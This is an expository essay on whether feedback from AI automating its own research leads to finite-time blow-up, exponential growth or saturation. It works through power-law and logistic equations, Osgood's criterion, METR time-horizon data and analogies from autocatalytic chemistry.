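# When feedback in automated AI research leads to blow-up and when to saturation

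## How AI research feeds back into itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Writers apply the term to very different degrees of automation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole range, from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The process is under way at the large AI companies, with people still directing it. Its long-run course is an open question, because a process that feeds on its own output can speed up without limit, grow at a steady rate, or slow down and level off.

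### One turn of the loop

A company with a fixed stock of computer chips can use some of them to run AI systems that do research by writing code, launching test runs and reading the results. Sometimes the systems find a better training method, or a way to get the same answer with less calculation, and the company builds the improvement into its next model. The same chips then yield more useful AI work, and part of that work goes back into research.

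The software level, usually written A, is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of hardware yields. It covers algorithms and training methods but not chips. A higher software level can feed back into research in two ways. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers at once. If the software level doubles, the company can run 20,000 of the same quality, or it can keep 10,000 and make each of them more capable. Most mathematical models use the first route because it is easy to write down. In these models, the amount of AI labour equals the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour and leaves out intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the company can always work on intelligence as well.

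A company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allow. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a research summary by Alan Chan and many co-authors, puts the number of people now doing frontier AI research in the thousands and argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, running code and using tools. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans'. The ratio measures how much the staff use agents, but it is little evidence of how much faster the research goes, because an hour of running time doesn't necessarily produce an hour's worth of results.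 OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic runs something like a small version of the loop. According to *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People set the goal and the measure for this task in advance, but much of real research consists of choosing them.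 For research work as a whole, GovAI cites a figure from Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision as of August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see a better tool inside a human workflow, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Usage figures can't settle which is right, because heavy use is expected in either case. The difference is that in a self-improvement loop, even a weak one, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

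### What improves, and what the chips are doing

AI could also work on hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback loops through software, chip quality (AI designs better chips) and chip quantity (AI and robots build more factories and chips). They expect the software loop to start first because it is entirely virtual and its main delay is the roughly three months a company needs to train a new leading model. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and build up a stock of chips, and a new factory takes years.

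Computing power per dollar, spending on hardware and algorithmic efficiency have all been growing for a long time under human direction. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that they grow by factors of about 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", the amount of old-style computing that would match today's chips and software. Each factor is uncertain, and some estimates of the software factor run to 6. On the central estimates, though, chips contribute a factor of 3.75 (1.5 times 2.5) and software a factor of 3, so a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips would lose the larger factor.

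The chips in a company's stock also do different jobs, and the difference matters for almost every later argument about limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by economists and AI researchers, keep three uses apart:

- Training compute produces the model that the company will use or sell.
- Experimental compute tests ideas, mostly in runs whose results no customer ever touches.
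- Inference compute runs finished models. In the research loop, this is the computing power on which the AI researchers themselves "live".

Final training runs account for a small part of what AI companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The shares for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures are for spending, which overstates the amount of computation done in experiments because chips sit idle more often there than in final runs. Still, the pattern holds across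 companies whose spending differs more than twentyfold.

Companies also use the same chips to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and serving its users. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what the companies spend on running AI researchers, but they quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

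A chip that is running an AI researcher cannot run experiments at the same time. If a company doubles its AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips, it therefore has less computing power left to test the workforce's ideas. Better software helps because the same workforce then needs fewer chips, but how much it helps depends on whether the experiments also need less computing power.

### Growth rates, doubling times and elasticities

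A quantity's growth rate is its change per unit of time, divided by its present size. If the software level is 100 and gains 5 in a month, its growth rate is 5% a month. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large, which is a little over 14 months at a steady 5% a month. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

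Software has improved at a similar pace on at least one measure. Cunningham and colleagues look at the training time a developer needs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency again doubled about every nine months. The researchers note that the measure is narrow because it leaves out what a model can do beyond predicting text, and that it may not carry over to much larger models.

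Doubling times are enough to tell the main kinds of growth apart. In the table, each quantity's first doubling takes about 12 months.

| Kind of growth | First six doublings, in months | What comes after |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Another doubling every 12 months |
| Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 | Every further doubling falls before month 24 |
| Logistic, starting at 1% of its ceiling | 12.2, 12.4, 12.7, 13.6, 15.7, 23.0 | The seventh doubling never finishes |

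In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they take less than 24 months in total, so the quantity passes every finite value before that date. This is called a blow-up, or a finite-time singularity. Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee one. If the nth doubling took 12 months divided by n (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the growth rate would rise without bound, but so would the total time, so the quantity would stay finite at every date. This growth is super-exponential but does not blow up. The next section gives the equations that produce each kind of growth.

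The logistic row describes saturation, in which a quantity follows an S-shaped curve and levels off towards a ceiling. Its first four doublings each take between 12.2 and 13.6 months. With ordinary measurement error, this would look like exponential growth, and the slowdown would become clear only once the quantity had covered a good part of the distance to its ceiling. Growth can also slow without a ceiling. A quantity that gains a fixed amount every year can double in one year, then in two, then in four, and it still eventually passes every level.

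Elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to produce twice as many improvements.

In a feedback loop, the input can be the software level itself and the output can be the amount of improvement per month. In the earlier example, software at a level of 100 gains 5 a month. Suppose it reaches 200 with the same chips and human staff. If it now gains 10 a month, the elasticity is 1 and the growth rate is still 5%. If it gains 15, the growth rate has risen to 7.5%, and if it gains only 7, the rate has dropped to 3.5%. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the elasticity exceeds 1, counting every path by which better software speeds up the research. If it does, the growth rate climbs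 with no outside help, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The elasticity may exceed 1 only for a while, however, in which case the acceleration is temporary. Economists usually put the same test in terms of returns to research, the number of doublings of the software level that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces.

### Good's argument and two meanings of "explosion"

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

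Good's conclusion does not follow from his premise alone. Ord notes that Good left implicit that the second machine has to design a third, and so on. Even if each machine does design a better one, the argument does not establish how large the improvements are or how long they take. Suppose a machine with a design ability of 100 builds one of 150, which builds one of 175, which builds one of 187.5, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. Or suppose each machine is 10% better than its maker but takes twice as long to build. Ability then grows without limit, but its growth rate roughly halves at every step. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the two most likely causes of such a slowdown in practice are ideas that get harder to find and inputs that the loop cannot supply for itself.

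A feedback loop also doesn't require a machine as capable as the one Good assumed. The systems at OpenAI and Anthropic already do research, though they fall well short of his ultraintelligent machine. If the elasticity were high enough, growth could start to accelerate while people still did part of the work.

"Explosion" now has two meanings. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a blow-up. Davidson and colleagues mean very fast progress driven by a feedback loop. They set no threshold for the speed, and their definition allows an explosion without acceleration, if AI made progress much faster once and the pace then held steady. GovAI also defines the term by speed, as years of progress compressed into months or less. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "singularity" just as loosely, for any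 rapid take-off, including growth whose equations contain no singularity.

The strict meaning of "blow-up" applies to models. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; those who use equations that blow up think the equations may fit well over some long stretch and then fail. That is still a serious claim, since the stretch could cover many orders of magnitude. From here on, "blow-up" means only that a quantity in a model passes every finite value before a fixed date, and "acceleration" means a long but finite speed-up. On the GPT-2 measure, the last nine doublings of software efficiency took close to seven years. If the next nine took one year and progress then stopped, that would be an explosion in GovAI's sense but not a blow-up.

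## When a single feedback loop reaches infinity in finite time

The simplest model of a feedback loop has one quantity, the software level A, and assumes that the speed at which A rises depends only on A itself. Chips and human staff stay fixed. Most models use a power of A:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the gain in A per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent, which is the same as the elasticity in the previous section. In that section's example, if the monthly gain rises from 5 to 15 when the software level doubles, p is about 1.58, because 2 to the power 1.58 is about 3. If the gain rises only from 5 to 7, p is about 0.49.

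### Solving the power-law equation

Dividing both sides by A^p puts everything that involves A on one side. Adding up the small steps from the starting level A0 then gives a formula for A at any time t. If p is not 1, the formula is

A(t) = A0 × [1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p − 1))

where g is the starting growth rate, equal to kA0^(p − 1). If p is exactly 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, A(t) = A0 × e^(gt).

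When p is above 1, the quantity in square brackets starts at 1 and falls at a steady pace. It reaches zero at the time

t* = 1/((p − 1)g)

Since A depends on a negative power of the bracket, A passes every finite value before t*. When p is below 1, the bracket rises instead. A still passes every finite value eventually, but its proportional growth rate keeps falling. A grows roughly like the square of time when p is 0.5, and linearly when p is 0.

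Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, derive the same formula for the blow-up time of cracks in a material such as an aircraft wing, which lengthen faster the longer they are. The equation stops applying when the crack reaches the edge of the wing, which happens before the blow-up time. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, apply the formula to AI and show that the power law doesn't have to hold exactly. If capability always improves at least as fast as a power law with an exponent above 1, it blows up no later than it would under that power law.

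Suppose A starts at 1 and its starting growth rate is 50% a year. Three growth exponents then give these levels:

| Time | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 2 years | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 years | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 32 | 148 | Blow-up |

(The exponential reaches 1.65 after one year and not 1.5 because the growth compounds continuously.)

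After a year, the highest and lowest figures differ by only 5%, which is far too small to detect if measurements can be off by a factor of two. The curve for p = 1.2 takes about 4.4 years to reach twice the level of the exponential curve, which is almost half the time to the blow-up. The growth rates diverge a little sooner (after one year they are 45%, 50% and 56%), but estimating a growth rate requires comparing two uncertain levels.

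The blow-up date is also very sensitive to the exponent p. With the same starting growth rate of 50% a year, an exponent of 2 (the hyperbolic case in the previous section's table of doubling times) gives a blow-up after two years. An exponent of 1.1 gives 20 years, and 1.02 gives a century. A researcher who estimates p at 1.1, give or take 0.1, can therefore conclude only that the blow-up is at least ten years away and may never happen.

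### Osgood's criterion

There is no particular reason why research should follow a power law at every level. In the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), the function f can have any shape. A small climb of size dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. The time needed to climb from A0 to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

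A blows up exactly when f stays positive at every level from A0 upwards and this integral is finite. The integral then equals the blow-up time. f must stay positive because A can't climb past a level at which f is zero. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues credit this test to W. F. Osgood, who published it in 1898. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) gives a modern statement.

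The previous section's doubling times give a quick way to apply the test. In a power law with p = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total time.

If f(A) = A log A, using natural logarithms, the growth rate is log A, which rises linearly with the number of doublings so far. The nth doubling therefore takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, as in the previous section's example of super-exponential growth, and A never blows up. The exact solution follows from setting L = log A. L rises at a speed equal to A's growth rate, which is L itself, so dL/dt = L. L therefore grows exponentially, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is called double-exponential growth.

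If the growth rate is (log A)^2 instead, so that f(A) = A(log A)^2, the equation for L becomes dL/dt = L^2. This is a power law with an exponent of 2, so L reaches infinity in finite time, and so does A. The nth doubling of A now takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n^2, and these times have a finite sum.

Growth that never blows up can still be faster for years than growth that does. Suppose A starts at 2.72, so that log A is 1, and dA/dt = 0.5 × A log A, which again gives a starting growth rate of 50% a year. After nine years A has grown by a factor of more than 10^38. The power law with p = 1.2 has grown by a factor of 100,000 and overtakes only in the last year before its blow-up. A can also remain small until just before a blow-up. If dA/dt = e^A, with time in years, A is only about 14 a millionth of a year before the blow-up.

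Real research could fall between exponential growth and blow-up, but the range is narrow. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a case in which A log A could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers, each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another's results. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form earlier, partly because infinite knowledge from a finite world made no sense to him. But the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of A, so even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate work, would push growth back below exponential. Ord grants that the range is narrow, and considers it important mainly because it becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time, which a later section covers.

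### Logistic growth and the limits of finite data

The logistic equation adds a ceiling, K, to exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The growth rate, k(1 − A/K), is 99% of k when A is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% of k at 10%, and 50% of k at 50%. The curve has its inflection point at 50% of the ceiling, where it stops bending upwards and starts bending downwards. At the ceiling, f is zero, so the positivity condition fails and A levels off.

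With a starting level of 1, k at 50% a year and a ceiling of 1,000, A reaches 12.0 after five years, against 12.2 for the pure exponential. After nine years the figures are 83 and 90. By year 15 the difference is obvious, with A at 644 and the exponential at 1,808. Ord points out that the same kind of braking term can stop super-exponential growth.

Osgood's criterion shows why no finite stretch of data can settle whether a feedback loop reaches infinity in finite time. Data from the starting level up to today's level cover only the first part of the integral, which is always finite because it equals the time that has passed. Whether the whole integral is finite depends on f at levels that no system has reached.

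The trends in the table above can reverse if the growth exponent changes, so even five years of perfect measurements could lead to the wrong forecast. With an exponent of 1.2, A reaches 32 after five years and its growth rate rises to 100% a year. If the exponent then drops to 1, A keeps doubling about every eight months and never blows up. With an exponent of 0.8, the growth rate falls to 33% a year after five years. If the exponent then rises to 1.2, A blows up 15 years after the change.

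Even a steadily rising growth rate does not prove that a quantity will reach infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30% and so on. It follows the curve e^(0.05t^2), with t in months, which rises roughly 1,300-fold in a year but is finite at every date.

Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about testing. They propose that companies estimate the growth exponent from records of computing power, electricity use and benchmark scores, and use it to certify that runaway growth won't happen. Their theorems are sound, but they rule out a blow-up only if there is a limit on growth at all higher levels, and past records don't establish one. Ord's more modest view seems right. An exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for a blow-up and an exponent below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is decisive. For most practical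 purposes, a company or government only needs to know how fast the next few doublings will come, and a good estimate of p helps with that even if the power law stops holding later.

### Changing the measure

So far, A has been a quantity with a definite scale, but intelligence has no agreed scale. Even if everyone ranked AI systems in the same order, it would be unclear what it means for one to be twice as intelligent as another.

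Ord uses chess to illustrate the problem. Programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 points multiply strength by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially in strength.

Measuring log A instead of A changes the growth exponent. If A grows exponentially, its exponent is 1, but log A grows by the same amount every year, so the exponent for log A is 0. If A grows double-exponentially, log A grows exponentially. "Super-exponential progress" therefore means little unless the measure is specified. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that if effective compute keeps growing exponentially, capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

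A strictly increasing rescaling of the benchmark losses (the error scores that Jafari and colleagues start from) can change their estimates of the exponent, although they state that it can't. With a single benchmark, for example, a rescaling that replaces the capability score with its logarithm would change an exponent of 1 to 0.

This kind of rescaling does not remove a blow-up. If A passes every finite value before a certain date, so does log A. Ord calls two measures "similar" if growth without bound in either one implies growth without bound in the other. If one of two similar measures blows up, the other does too, at the same time.

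A measure can become infinite because performance has reached its maximum. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 10% of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This growth is exactly hyperbolic, with a growth exponent of 2, but in the tenth year the error rate falls by the same one percentage point as in every other year, to zero. If the error rate halved each year instead, the number of tasks per failure would grow exponentially and stay finite.

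Ord compares this to a puzzle in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains whatever coordinates are used.

If the software level blew up, a fixed stock of chips would yield unlimited AI work of the kind the efficiency measure counts. Ord doubts that this would bring unlimited ability of every kind. Much recent training has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and systems might still do poorly on tasks without such a check, however much computing power they had.

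### Task length as a measure of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then has AI agents try the same tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

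The time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. Suppose an agent fails at random at a constant rate, averaging one failure per ten hours of human-equivalent work. Its chance of finishing a task then falls exponentially with the task's length and reaches 50% at about 6.9 hours. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, and a failure rate of zero makes it infinite. Real agents' failures don't follow such a simple pattern, but the example shows how the horizon could pass every finite value without anything else becoming infinite. The agent would have become reliable at tasks of that kind, whatever their length. It might still be slow to learn from few examples, lack originality, or use far more computing power than another system would need for the same work.

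Forecasters also have reason to expect an infinite horizon. In a note on the measure's limits, one of the researchers who devised it says there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board, would have an infinite horizon (METR, 2026). Growth in the horizon would then have to become super-exponential eventually. The researcher also warns that forecasts depend heavily on the shape of that growth. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a single parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating that parameter.

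Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that an exponential with a doubling time of about seven months fitted the time horizons of leading models from 2019 to 2025 very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted badly. They did not use a logistic curve to predict a plateau, because small changes in such early data would greatly change the fitted ceiling.

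Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a curve with an inflection point to METR's data up to November 2025. The inflection fell in June 2025, and the curve came closer to the measured time horizons than METR's exponential did. The comparison is biased towards their curve, because it has an extra parameter and they fitted it to minimise errors in hours. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling from two minutes to four the same weight as one from two hours to four. Ge and colleagues said that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

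Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by that fit. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling must have been below five hours. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Ge and colleagues also had a two-part model, which allowed separately for the recent gains from training models to reason step by step. Its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows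 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. These results are evidence against an early plateau, but they have little bearing on a later one and are not evidence of a blow-up.

Equal steps on the time scale are not equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant pace, measured by difficulty, would have appeared to speed up as its horizon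 entered the 2-to-30-minute range and to slow down as it left.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. In the November tests, it also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is real research work that calls for judgment, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models with an infinite horizon on automatically scored software tasks might still fail to design a useful evaluation, so the time horizon is a poor stand-in for A in an equation about AI improving AI.

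## What autocatalytic chemistry shows about growth

In the equations so far, modellers assume or estimate the growth exponent p. In chemistry, p follows from how molecules meet, react and separate, so chemists can derive it from a mechanism and check it in the laboratory. A catalyst speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In the autocatalytic reactions relevant here, one of the products catalyses its own formation, so the more product there is, the faster new product forms.

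The simplest case is A + X → 2X. A molecule of X meets a molecule of raw material A, which chemists often call food, and turns it into a second X. In a well-stirred liquid, doubling the concentration of either ingredient doubles the number of encounters, so by the law of mass action the reaction's speed is proportional to the product of the two concentrations. If an experimenter keeps the food at a fixed concentration a, the concentration x of X obeys dx/dt = kax. This is the power law with an exponent of 1, and X grows exponentially.

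### Copies that stick to their templates

Some molecules copy themselves by acting as templates. The template holds two half-length pieces side by side until they join. The joined piece is a new template, but it is still stuck to the old one, and the two must separate before either can make another copy.

Let c be the concentration of all templates, and f the concentration of free ones. Pairs form when two free templates meet, so at equilibrium their concentration is Kf² for some constant K. Each pair contains two templates, which gives

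c = f + 2Kf²

If nearly all the templates are in pairs, the first term is negligible, and f is proportional to the square root of c. Only free templates can pick up new pieces, so the speed of copying is also proportional to the square root:

dc/dt = k√c

The growth exponent is 1/2, meaning that the copying rate is proportional to the square root of the template concentration, c. Four times as many templates therefore make copies only twice as fast. Starting from almost nothing, c grows as the square of time, which chemists call parabolic growth. The cause is product inhibition, in which the copies hinder further copying.

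If pairs separated easily, nearly every template would be free, and the exponent would be 1. *Templates, autocatalysis and molecular replication* (Bag and von Kiedrowski, 1996) shows that this requires the template with its two separate pieces to be more stable than the finished pair, but the finished pair is usually more stable. As long as the pieces join slowly compared with the pairing and unpairing, the exponent depends only on these stabilities. Joining the pieces faster raises k and speeds up growth, but growth remains parabolic.

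### Measuring the square-root law

Günter von Kiedrowski built the first such system in 1986, without enzymes. The template was a six-base strand of DNA, formed when a chemical joined two three-base pieces. The pieces also joined without a template, often enough to hide the S-shaped curve that autocatalysis should produce. Bag and von Kiedrowski describe how chemists detected the feedback anyway, by adding ready-made template at the start and measuring how much faster the reaction went. The part of the reaction rate due to the template rose with the square root of the template concentration. A modified version of the system later produced the S-shaped curve directly, and the early part of the curve resembled a parabola more than an exponential.

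Plöger and von Kiedrowski (2011), in *A Self-Replicating Peptide Nucleic Acid*, repeated the test with a synthetic relative of DNA that has an uncharged backbone. They mixed the two pieces at 5 millimoles per litre each, added different amounts of template, and tracked the product over time. They then fitted two models, one in which the pieces joined only on their own and one that added copying by templates, with an exponent of 1/2. In the most efficient of their first mixtures, at 10 °C, the typical error was 3.2% without the template term and 0.9% with it. The fitted constants imply that the pieces joined about three times as fast through templates as on their own with one millimole per litre of template, and about six times as fast with four. At room temperature, the template term did not improve the fit. Because the chemists set the exponent to 1/2 in advance, their result is good evidence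 of copying by templates but weaker evidence for the exact exponent. The earlier measurements of speed against template concentration test the exponent more directly.

Other groups found the same law in other molecules, including short proteins. *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry* (Strazewski, 2019) describes how von Kiedrowski's group then got around it. The chemists fixed each template to a solid surface. When a copy came loose, they fixed it to another part of the surface, where it could no longer pair with its parent. Changing what happened to copies after they formed was enough to raise the exponent from 1/2 to 1, which made growth exponential.

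### Replicators that help one another

A hypercycle is a ring of self-copying molecules in which each molecule also catalyses the copying of the next. The chemist Manfred Eigen introduced the idea in 1971 and developed it with Peter Schuster (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, *Hypercycle*, 2016). Eigen proposed it as a solution to a puzzle about the origin of life. Long genetic molecules need machinery that corrects copying errors, but only long genetic molecules can encode that machinery. A ring of short molecules could together carry more information than any one of them alone.

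Craciun, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Autocatalytic systems and recombination*, give the equations for a ring of three, with all constants set to 1:

dx₁/dt = x₁x₃, dx₂/dt = x₂x₁, dx₃/dt = x₃x₂

The relative growth rate of each molecule equals the concentration of its helper. If all three start at the same concentration x, they stay equal, and each obeys dx/dt = x². The growth exponent is 2, so growth is hyperbolic. With a starting concentration of 1, all three concentrations blow up at time 1.

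The exponent also determines what happens when two replicators compete for the same food in a reactor with a steady flow. The last column of the table follows *The monetary growth order* by von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), who wanted to apply the same equation to interest on money.

| Mechanism | Growth exponent | Outcome of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Templates that stick to their copies | 1/2 (parabolic) | Both survive; a replicator 10 times as efficient ends up 100 times as common |
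| Plain copying | 1 (exponential) | The more efficient replicator drives out the other |
| Replicators that catalyse one another | 2 (hyperbolic) | The winner has the larger product of efficiency and starting concentration |

With hyperbolic growth, then, a replicator half as efficient as its rival still wins if it starts out more than twice as common.

### Which networks blow up

*Autocatalytic Networks* (Joshi and Craciun, 2020) extends the hypercycle to networks of any shape, called hyperchains. A hyperchain is a set of molecular species with arrows between them. An arrow from Y to X stands for the reaction X + Y → 2X + Y, in which Y helps X copy itself and comes out unchanged. An arrow can also lead from a species to itself, and every species has at least one arrow. Under mass action, each arrow into X adds a term proportional to the helper's concentration to X's growth rate.

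The smallest hyperchain has one species and one arrow, from X to itself. The reaction is X + X → 2X + X, or 2X → 3X for short, and it gives

dx/dt = kx², with the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

The concentration therefore blows up at time 1/(kx₀).

Joshi and Craciun prove that a hyperchain is free of blow-up exactly when its arrows contain no cycle, where an arrow from a species to itself counts as a cycle. In the ring of three, all three species blow up at time 1. Removing the arrow from X₃ to X₁ turns the ring into a chain. X₁ then has no helper and stays at 1, X₂ grows exponentially, and X₃ grows double-exponentially because its growth rate is itself growing exponentially. X₃ is at 5.6 at time 1 and nearly 200 million at time 3, but it is finite at every date. A longer chain would add further layers of exponentials and still never blow up.

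The proof for a ring is by contradiction. Suppose every concentration stayed finite forever. Each species' growth rate would then rise without bound, because its helper's concentration does. A quantity with such a growth rate ends up larger than the growth rate itself, except during stretches of time with a finite total length. So X₂ would almost always exceed X₁, X₃ would exceed X₂, and X₁ would exceed X₃, which is impossible because X₁ would then exceed itself. The argument doesn't depend on the rate constants, so weak arrows delay the blow-up but can't prevent it.

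Not every feedback loop blows up. The reaction A + X → 2X is a feedback loop, but with a steady supply of food, X only grows exponentially. Every species in a hyperchain that has a helper already copies itself, and the helper adds a second layer of feedback by speeding up the copying. The theorem also assumes a vessel of fixed size, food that never runs out, and catalysts that can serve any number of templates.

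### What removes the blow-up in a real vessel

In a closed vessel the food runs out. If x is the concentration of product and M is the combined concentration of food and product, the food left is M − x, and plain copying follows the logistic equation, dx/dt = kx(M − x). An example in *Leveraging autocatalytic reactions for chemical domain image classification* starts with 100,000 times as much food as catalyst. The catalyst takes about 16.6 of its initial doubling times to use up half the food, and only about 3.2 more to reach 90% of its final level.

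Limited food also stops hyperbolic growth. For 2X → 3X with one unit of food per copy, the equation becomes dx/dt = kx²(M − x), and the growth rate is kx(M − x). This rate rises until half the food is gone, whereas in plain copying it falls from the start. With the same starting amounts, the product would double more than 15 times at an increasing growth rate and then level off.

An experimenter can keep the reaction going by pumping in fresh food and letting the mixture flow out. *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology* gives the equations for plain copying in such a reactor. If the inflowing food has concentration a₀ and the liquid flows through at rate r, the product stops growing and settles at a concentration of a₀ − r/k. With a₀ = 10 and k = 1, a flow rate of 2 leaves the product at 8. At a flow rate above 10, the product disappears because it washes out faster than it can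 copy itself.

Catalysts can also become fully occupied. A catalyst molecule needs some time for each copy it helps to make, so it has a maximum output however many templates surround it. A common formula for the growth rate of mutually catalysing replicators at equal concentrations is then kx/(K + x), where K is the concentration at which the catalysts work at half their maximum speed. The whole equation is

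dx/dt = kx²/(K + x)

When x is far below K, the right-hand side is close to (k/K)x², so growth is hyperbolic. When x is far above K, the right-hand side is close to kx, so growth is exponential. In the next table, K is 100 and k is 100% an hour.

| Concentration | Growth rate per hour without a limit | Growth rate per hour with catalysts that fill up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
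| 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10,000% | 99% |

Up to a concentration of 10, measurements with ordinary errors would hardly separate the two columns. Yet only the first leads to a blow-up.

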